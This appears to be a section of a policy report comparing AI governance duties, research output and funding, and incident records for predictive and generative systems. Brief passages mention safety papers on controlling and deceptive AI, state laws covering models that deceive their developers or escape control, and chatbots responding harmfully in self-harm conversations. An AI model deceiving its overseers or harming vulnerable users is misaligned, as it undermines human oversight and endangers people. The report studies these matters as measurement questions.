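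Above all, a document can mention a subject without imposing a duty. In the related coverage scores for risks and sectors, a document gets the top score of 3 for several clear sentences on a subject, whether or not they are binding. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* compared 21 policy instruments with a list of risks. In nearly nine of ten combinations, it found that the instrument either did not address the risk or used language without practical force. Its categories differ from MIT's, so its results cannot be used to correct the map's totals, but they show how much counts of mentions and counts of duties can differ.

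Between May 2024 and May 2026, Colorado's legislature passed an AI law, delayed it and then replaced it. A count of policy documents could record these as three measures on automated decisions, but in early December 2026 no company in the state yet had a duty under any of them.

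## Where research effort and money have gone

Research papers are easier to count than legal duties because conferences publish dated lists of accepted papers. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences, which they call mainstream, cover machine learning or language processing. The other three specialise in ethics and society and published only 2.5 percent of the papers.

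The ethics class covered papers mainly about harm that AI does to people or groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and on catastrophic risk.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 |
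| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 |

The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, about when work begun after ChatGPT's release would likely have been written and reviewed.

Ethics research grew faster than the conferences did, and its share of all papers stayed between about 5 and 7 percent throughout. It lost ground only relative to safety research, falling from 90 percent of papers on either topic in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025.

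At the mainstream conferences in 2025, 6.4 percent of papers were on safety and 4.2 percent were on ethics. Silva and Oduro's totals imply that the ethics share averaged about 4.1 percent over the previous five years, so the fall they describe was from a temporary peak. The specialist conferences' share of ethics papers also fell, from 40 percent in 2020–2022 to 32 percent in 2023–2025, so ethics researchers were not moving to their own conferences.

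### Ethics papers and predictive systems

These figures don't settle the first two claims of neglect, because "ethics" covers more than predictive systems. A paper on racist stereotypes in a chatbot's stories counts as ethics, and so does one on copyright in training data. The table gives the main subject of some of the 4,226 ethics papers.

| Main subject | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 949 |
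| Allocative fairness (who gets opportunities and resources) | 883 |
| Representational harm and social bias | 690 |
| Unequal quality of service | 205 |
| Contesting decisions and obtaining recourse | 70 |
| Audits of algorithms for bias and other faults | 67 |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 |
| Public-sector AI | 25 |

The count of 27 papers on surveillance and policing understates the research on these subjects, because each paper is counted under only one main subject. A study of COMPAS could fall under allocative fairness, and a study of face recognition errors by skin colour could fall under unequal quality of service. Still, the last two rows total 52 papers in six years, fewer than nine a year across ten conferences.

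Other work on predictive systems is in neither class. Silva and Oduro put robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models in a separate reliability class. A paper on whether a tumour classifier keeps its accuracy at a second hospital would probably go there, although it addresses one of the main ways predictive systems fail. They also left out journals, so their count omits the landmark study of the health-cost algorithm, which appeared in *Science*.

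Their analysis of papers on race comes closer to separating generative models from classification and prediction systems. They found 254 papers in which race was an important topic. Among ethics papers, the yearly number rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and the number about language models or other generative models rose from 1 to 37. That leaves about 16 papers on everything else in 2020 and 32 in 2025. The counts are small, and the researchers identified generative models by a rough keyword match, but this other work still doubled while its share of the research on race fell from 94 to 46 percent. It also fell from about 23 to 16 in every 10,000 accepted papers.

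The type of evidence in these papers matters as much as their number, since most known failures were discovered through records from the places where the systems were used. Only 0.8 percent of safety papers, about 17 in six years, drew on systems in actual use, compared with 4.8 percent of ethics papers, or about 200. Audits appeared in 0.4 percent of safety papers and 4.9 percent of ethics papers, while more than two-thirds of ethics papers relied at least partly on automated metrics. If every safety researcher had worked on ethics instead, and one in twenty of their papers had drawn on deployed systems, they would have produced only about 105 such papers over the six years instead of 17.

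The complaint about remote catastrophes does not describe the safety papers very well either. Interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers), red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 percent of them. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Laboratories publish much of their work on those subjects outside conferences, so this figure also understates how much of it exists.

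### How far to trust the labels

Silva and Oduro used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to classify 69,290 papers from their titles and abstracts alone, following written definitions. The first stage sorted each paper into one of four classes (ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning) and kept 8,374 possible ethics and safety papers, erring towards inclusion in uncertain cases. In the second stage, a later version of the model processed the same abstracts with longer instructions and removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a minor point, leaving 6,408.

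The researchers then ran samples through a second model, Gemma 4, and compared the labels. They report raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85 percent of the time on whether ethics or safety was a real goal of the paper, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers pass this second check, so two models that answered at random in the same proportions would agree about 72 percent of the time. Kappa corrects for that chance agreement, which gives (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.46.

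One of the two researchers judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's labels in 96 cases. This check is useful but limited, because the researcher applied the study's own definitions and saw only disagreements, so mistakes that both models made would have gone unnoticed. The growth in safety papers is much too large for such errors to explain, and it has the same shape before and after the second stage. The small difference between 1,213 ethics papers and 1,282 safety papers is less certain.

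The definition of safety affects the result more than the model's mistakes do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted papers at twelve conferences over roughly the same years, but treated robustness and explainability as safety. It found 2,959 papers purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety over the whole period. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers from that study to their own data. Of these, they had classified 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27 percent of the safety papers as safety and another 31 percent as reliability. The 38-fold rise is therefore a rise in work on advanced models, and little can be inferred from it about older research on making classifiers dependable.

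### Research on fairness

A July 2026 survey of bias research by Shrestha and colleagues gives a narrower count, more closely related to predictive systems. They searched several databases for papers on bias, decision-making and AI, followed citations to find more, and checked the results by hand. The resulting 692 papers include 53 from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025.

By this measure, output almost tripled in four years, and nearly all of the increase came before 2024. The growth came from work on general fairness methods and language models, while research on health care held steady. By main subject, 46 percent of the papers concern general methods, 22 percent language models, 17 percent health care and 10 percent recommender systems. The rest concern methods for data arranged as networks. The breakdown has no separate category for policing or welfare.

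The number of fairness papers found by Shrestha and colleagues grew by 8 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the number of papers accepted at the ten conferences rose by 88 percent. This is weak evidence that fairness research's share fell. Shrestha and colleagues searched for papers and then followed citations, a method that favors papers with many citation links, and recent papers have had less time to gain them. They also did not count AI papers in general, so their data cannot show what share were about fairness.

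Older work on predictive systems is still influential. The 2019 study of the health-cost algorithm is the most cited of the 692 papers, with 5,913 citations. A paper on the dangers of large language models is second, with 5,297. Citation counts don't measure whether hospitals have stopped using cost as a label.

Research on a system can also grow more slowly than its use. British police have expanded live face recognition so quickly that research on it could have increased while the amount of research per deployment fell.

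### Two fields that seldom meet

Roytburg and Miller examined whether safety and ethics researchers work together by mapping co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1 percent joined two people in the same category, a stronger separation than random shuffling of the labels produced. The few links between the fields depend on a small number of people and papers. About 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of these links, and when the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose to 90.7 percent.

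However, 51 percent of the authors in this network were classed as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both fields. A single paper that used one term from each list was enough to qualify. The 83.1 percent figure therefore measures who writes with whom, and many of these people had at least touched on both subjects.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, some of them preprints from laboratories' websites. Among frequent terms, "facial recognition" and "recourse" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" almost only in the safety papers. The collections are nearly equal in size because of how the researchers assembled them, so their sizes don't show which field grew.

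A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field's arguments and how far it combined the two fields. It rated 95.4 percent of papers low on both measures and 163 papers high on at least one. Of those 163, 32 attacked the other field's framing, 72 presented the two fields' concerns side by side, and 59 worked on a joint problem.

The scale is rather subjective. The researchers checked 272 papers, and their first round gave a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers, which makes the later figures less independent. The label "disengagement" also often sounds worse than it is, since someone testing a sepsis alert has no particular need to discuss whether a future AI might escape human control.

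Separation does matter where the fields share a technical problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to distribution shift, which can occur when a model is moved to a new hospital. Safety researchers study how the model's performance declines, and ethics researchers study how its fairness changes. A hospital needs to know both about the same product. Yet none of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, which 20 percent of the disengaged papers covered. The fields mostly share an interest in teaching models human values, which would not help a hospital reduce its false alarms.

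### What funders have promised

Funding is harder to compare than papers because funders variously publish plans, awards, limits and promises. The largest amounts for AI safety come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists its commitments by year. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), published the AI Security Institute's allocation in April 2025 and its plans for the next four years that October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports a later increase.

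The other amounts come from a 2024 spending act of Congress and from announcements by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the European Commission and Humanity AI, a group of American foundations. The fifth column is a judgment based on each programme's stated purpose.

| Programme | Period | Amount | What the figure is | Systems it serves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon, Fairness in AI | From 2019, over three years | $20 million | Planned total | Mostly predictive | NSF |
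| NSF and partners, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–2024 | $20 million | Planned total | Both | NSF |
| Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society | From 2023 | $20 million | Award | Both | NSF |
| US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Up to $10 million | Spending limit | General-purpose | Congress |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2024 | $168 million | Commitments | Mostly general-purpose | Coefficient Giving |
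| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2025 | $351 million | Commitments | Mostly general-purpose | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Forecast of commitments | Mostly general-purpose | Coefficient Giving |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million | Allocation | General-purpose | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | Plan | General-purpose | DSIT |
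| UK AI Security Institute | Announced October 2026 | £120 million extra | Promised investment | General-purpose | HM Treasury |
| EU AI Office, help with assessing models | From 2025 | About €9 million | Value of contracts offered | General-purpose | European Commission |
| Humanity AI | From 2025, over five years | $500 million | Pledge | Both | Founding foundations |

None of these figures is a record of money paid out, and adding them up would be a mistake. Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money, though the recipient may spend it over several years. It approved $68 million over three years (about $23 million a year if spread evenly) for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, and it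 recently approved $160 million for a new organisation, Resolution.

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million. This differs from Coefficient Giving's own figure because the digest counts the public grants listed under two of the funder's funds. The digest also warns that some money appears twice when one funder gives through another. By its estimate, the second-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million in 2025, so Coefficient Giving's decisions largely determine the trend in private safety funding.

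British funding has grown less steadily. The planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 was 9 percent below the 2025/26 allocation even before inflation, and DSIT described it as enough to maintain current operations. The £120 million announced in October 2026 would raise the four-year total by half if the institute spends it over the same period, but HM Treasury did not say when it will be spent. None of the other three security items in the same package concerns software that scores or identifies people. They are £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

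Some British money reaches predictive systems through a programme whose name doesn't mention AI, so a search of the budget for "AI" would miss it. DSIT plans to raise the budget of the National Measurement System, which supports the laboratory that tested police face recognition, from £130 million in 2025/26 to £145 million in 2029/30. Face recognition can only be a very small part of that, since the programme covers many kinds of measurement, including timekeeping and radiation.

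### Money for fairness and the public interest

The NSF programme with Amazon is the clearest case of public money for research on predictive systems. They announced it in 2019 and planned to contribute $10 million each over three years. The grants supported research on fairness in areas such as medicine and public-sector decisions. At an average of $6.7 million a year, the programme was about a fiftieth the size of Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares one programme with a funder's whole safety portfolio. NSF also pays for fairness research through ordinary computer science grants, which the ratio leaves out.

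In 2023 NSF opened a programme of the same size, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy among its partners. It supports methods for guaranteeing that systems trained on data behave safely. Such systems can include a self-driving car's cameras as well as chatbots. That year NSF and the standards agency NIST also funded the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society at the University of Maryland and other universities. Its work on public participation and trust applies to both predictive and generative systems. NSF's emphasis thus widened from fairness to safety and trustworthiness, but still covered predictive systems.

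The sharpest cut came for a different reason in April 2025, when NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. The affected subjects it named included misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion. NSF ended more than 1,000 grants that spring, though a court later ordered it to restore some at the University of California. Research on algorithmic bias was vulnerable to these cuts because it almost always involves studying unequal treatment by race or sex. It is unclear how much of this research lost funding, because NSF did not classify the cancelled grants by type of AI.

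The contracts in the table are a small part of Europe's spending, which is spread across many programmes. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has also funded work on predictive systems, including FINDHR, a project on discrimination in hiring software. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, gives grants to civil society groups. Some campaign against biometric surveillance, some work on general-purpose models, and many do both.

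Humanity AI is the largest pledge of money for people affected by AI. Ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, pledged $500 million in October 2025 for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Spread evenly over five years, that is $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A grant to a trade union could help warehouse workers challenge an automated dismissal or illustrators challenge an image generator. Until the foundations report what each grant paid for, nobody can divide the total between predictive and generative systems.

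### Displacement or faster growth

The evidence shows that research effort and funding have grown faster for generative models than for predictive systems. It doesn't establish whether generative models took researchers or money away from predictive systems.

The ten conferences accepted 13,214 more papers in 2025 than in 2020, so conference space was not the constraint. Safety accounted for 1,248 of the additional papers and ethics for 895.

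Coefficient Giving increased its giving across all causes by more than 50 percent in 2025, and it expects to give significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. Its AI safety grants therefore did not have to come out of its other programmes. Evidence of displacement would be a donor that stopped supporting work on, say, benefit scores in order to fund model evaluations.

NSF's funding looks more like a shift from fairness to safety, since a fairness programme ended and a safety programme of equal size began soon afterwards. But the partners also changed. Amazon had offered its half for fairness research, and Open Philanthropy joined for safety, so NSF could not simply have moved either contribution from one subject to the other. The cancelled grants hurt some researchers, but the cancellations resulted from the government's opposition to diversity programmes, not from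 interest in chatbots.

Research on generative models is most likely to displace research on classification and prediction systems by competing for the same people. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", according to which a focus on existential risk diverts talent, money and attention from harm that is already happening, but they do not try to settle it. Coefficient Giving reports that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. Those salaries could lead a graduate who is able to study either hiring scores or language models to choose language models.

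A field can publish more while losing experienced researchers. Suppose 100 researchers worked on hiring and welfare algorithms in 2021, 30 of them moved to language models, and 50 newcomers joined. The field would have 120 people and publish more than before, despite losing nearly a third of its experienced researchers. To find out whether this happened, a study would have to track what researchers who wrote fairness papers before 2022 published afterwards, and compare them with researchers from another field. Roytburg and Miller already have the names and dates for thousands of papers, but they pooled all six years, so their results don't show whether the 2,328 authors in their mixed category changed subject or worked on both all along.

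## What incident records show and leave out

Counts of papers and grants show where researchers and funders put their effort, but not which AI systems do the most harm. Incident databases collect reports of harm, but the two best-known ones get most of their material from the news, which covers some kinds of harm far better than others.

### How the databases collect events

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020. Human editors check the submissions, merge reports about the same event and give the event a number. An event qualifies if somebody alleges that an AI system was involved in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. A small group supplies most of the reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's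 5,866 submissions. Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, reports in the regular review *AI Incident Roundup* that incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, compiles the other database automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. The monitor, the OECD's *AIM* (2025), held about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026.

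That total includes hazards, or possible harms, as well as actual harms. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the monitor earlier in the year, 5,312 of its 14,530 entries, or 37 percent, were hazards. Entries from September 2026 include a bank executive's warning that AI could destroy jobs and an argument about whether AI might crash the price of Bitcoin. Each counts as much as the entry on a US Border Patrol programme that analyses people's financial data and flags them for police stops, which have led to searches and criminal charges.

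### The shift to deepfakes

Before 2023, self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in the AI Incident Database. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) in TIME. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

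Researchers identified these trends by using a language model to sort the entries, and Booth notes that they had not fully validated it yet. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the results, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The model classes 26 percent of all entries as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and another 5 percent as banned, so the older subjects have not disappeared from the record.

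Other counts support the shift. The website Cybernews counted 346 incidents in the database for 2025, of which 179 (52 percent) involved deepfake audio, video or images, according to TechRound. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 362 for the same year, up from 233 in 2024, and explains that editors keep adding events to past years. If its total includes the same 346 incidents, the deepfake share is between 49 and 54 percent, depending on how many of the other 16 involved deepfakes. About 40 of the 148 entries that editors added between May and July 2026 concern events from 2025, so that year's total has kept growing.

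Generative models can also harm people who had no choice in their use, as scoring systems can. People choose to use chatbots, but a woman whose classmate makes a deepfake nude of her has no more say than a welfare recipient whom a city scores for fraud. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving generative models and finds that most harmed somebody other than the user.

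It is less clear that deepfakes now cause more harm than predictive systems. Atherton warns against treating the database's clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. In one example Atherton gives, reports of fake election videos in Kosovo prompted a search through older local news there. Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, therefore accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence in the May to July batch. Police who use their own records to decide where to patrol have a similar problem, because they find more crime where they look harder.

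### How a harm gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, and somebody must recognise that AI caused it. A record must exist and survive. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

Incident records would probably omit, for example, a credit score that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the system, and nobody identifies the pattern.

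The chances at each step multiply, so moderate differences can add up to a very large one. Suppose that a credit score wrongly costs 10,000 people a loan and that deepfake scams rob 500 people. In this invented example, each percentage applies to the cases that passed the step above it:

| Step | Credit score | Deepfake scams |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects the harm | 10% | 80% |
| They recognise that AI was involved | 10% | 50% |
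| A record survives | 50% | 80% |
| Somebody reports it publicly | 20% | 50% |
| The database picks up the report | 20% | 25% |
| The event fits the definition | 50% | 100% |
| **Chance of passing all six** | **0.01%** | **4%** |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 500 |
| Expected entries | 1 | 20 |

The credit score harms 20 times as many people but produces a twentieth as many entries. The trend in entries can also mislead. If a newspaper investigation raised the chance of detecting the credit harm from 10 to 40 percent, the expected number of entries would rise from one to four even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

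The databases are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and have the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues place a fatal self-driving car crash in the group most likely to appear, and algorithmic bias cases that reach the courts in the middle group. Slow harm from generative models is also hard to record. Li and colleagues give the gradual loss of human creativity as an example of damage that builds up without a single event to report. But many of the worst failures of predictive systems are slow too. Dutch parents lost childcare benefits for years before the pattern became a national scandal.

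### Late entries and entries that cover thousands of people

Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly because of a face recognition lead. The case entered the AI Incident Database as Incident 1476 between May and July 2026, about five years later. Earlier counts of 2021 face recognition incidents based on the database therefore left it out. An earlier roundup by Atherton lists a wrongful arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, that took more than two years to enter the database.

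Such delays distort the comparison with deepfakes if scam victims tell reporters within weeks while wrongly arrested people learn what happened only through a later lawsuit. Deepfakes' share of recent incidents would then fall as the late cases were added. The effect is probably modest, because editors also add old deepfakes. For example, Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes fake medical advertisements that had circulated in Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024.

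An entry can also cover one victim or thousands. Incident 1585 concerns more than 8,000 people whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake after its automated moderation flagged harmless images. Incident 1256 covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements. Each counts as one incident, as does a scam that cost one couple $45,000.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, often counts one event several times. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or follow-up story months later may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

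### Why a count is not a rate

Mengesha and colleagues identify three things that determine how many incidents a database records. Written as a formula, their point is:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance of being recorded

Incident counts depend partly on exposure, which is the number of opportunities for harm, such as loan decisions or face searches. If recorded incidents double, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, exposure may have doubled, or journalists may be reporting twice the share of incidents, and the count alone doesn't show which. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as their number has risen, which suggests that growing coverage of AI explains part of the rise.

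The self-harm example shows how far the measures can diverge. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot responded badly:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Bad responses (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
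| Conversations on the subject (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Bad responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | Down 44% |

Total harm rose even though the rate of harm per conversation fell. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers put the probability that use was growing while the rate of harm fell at 59 percent.

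Nobody can do the same calculation for most predictive systems. British police publish the number of face searches they run, but not how often a search led officers to the wrong person. Private lenders usually publish neither number for their credit scores. Mengesha and colleagues recommend calling a trend "unclassifiable" when the evidence is this thin, which is more honest than treating a lack of recorded incidents as a sign of safety.

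### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the main laws. Articles 73 and 55 of the EU's AI Act both concern "serious incidents". These are deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a much narrower category, the "critical safety incident".

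| Law | Who must report | Predictive harms it could capture | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases deployers | Unlawful discrimination by a hiring, credit or welfare score; possibly a wrongful arrest after a face match | Probably from December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Unlawful discrimination by a hiring product built on such a model, if the model's provider learns of it | Since August 2025 |
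| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Almost none | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Almost none | From 1 January 2027 |

The two state laws cover deaths or injuries that result from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control over one. They also cover harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe more likely. They don't cover a biased fraud score, however many people it harms.

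Article 73 matters most for people scored by software, mainly because of its clause on fundamental rights. Scores rarely cause deaths or power grid shutdowns, but many could break discrimination law. The provider normally has 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died. The start date in the table is inferred from the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules that Article 73 depends on. Article 73 has the same gaps as the high-risk list, so it would not cover patrol forecasts, insurance fraud scores or military targeting.

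A reporting duty helps with the later steps in the table of chances, since a provider that knows about an incident must report it to the authorities. It helps much less with the first two, because the provider of the postcode-based credit score could not report a pattern that nobody had noticed. Even companies that monitor their systems closely miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. People can report a service that stops working, but a rejected borrower sees only one decision and cannot tell that the score disadvantages a whole postcode.

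The EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out near misses. If a detective checks an alibi and drops a false face match before arresting anyone, the provider has no serious incident to report, although the same software may make the same error the next day. Incidents that are reported may never become public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the state laws do not require public disclosure either.

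### Courts, audits and registers

Court records contain details that news stories usually lack. A lawsuit can make a police force or company hand over documents, and a judge tests each side's account. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would bring in cases that journalists missed. But to sue, a person has to know about the score, find a lawyer and have lost enough to make a case worthwhile. Wrongful arrests therefore reach court more easily than slightly higher interest rates, even if the higher rates affect more people and cost more money in total.

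Audits are better than incident records for measuring how often a system fails, because an auditor can examine a random sample that includes people who never complained. Outside researchers, rather than patients' complaints, exposed the bias in the American health-cost algorithm. But an audit usually covers one system and depends on access to its data. Even a legal duty to audit may lead to few published audits, as researchers found with New York City's hiring law.

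Public registers of algorithms, such as the Dutch one that listed Amsterdam's welfare model, can show which systems exist before anything goes wrong. A complete register would also provide part of the missing exposure figure by showing how many agencies use a kind of software. It would need to include how many people each system scores to provide the rest. The registers available to the public are far from complete, because the EU's section for police and border systems is closed and several US departments were late with their inventories.

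Administrative records sometimes show how many decisions were made and what share were wrong. For example, the freedom-of-information requests about Britain's housing benefit software revealed how often its high-risk ratings were wrong and how many claims councils had reviewed needlessly. Few of those reviews would have made the news on their own.
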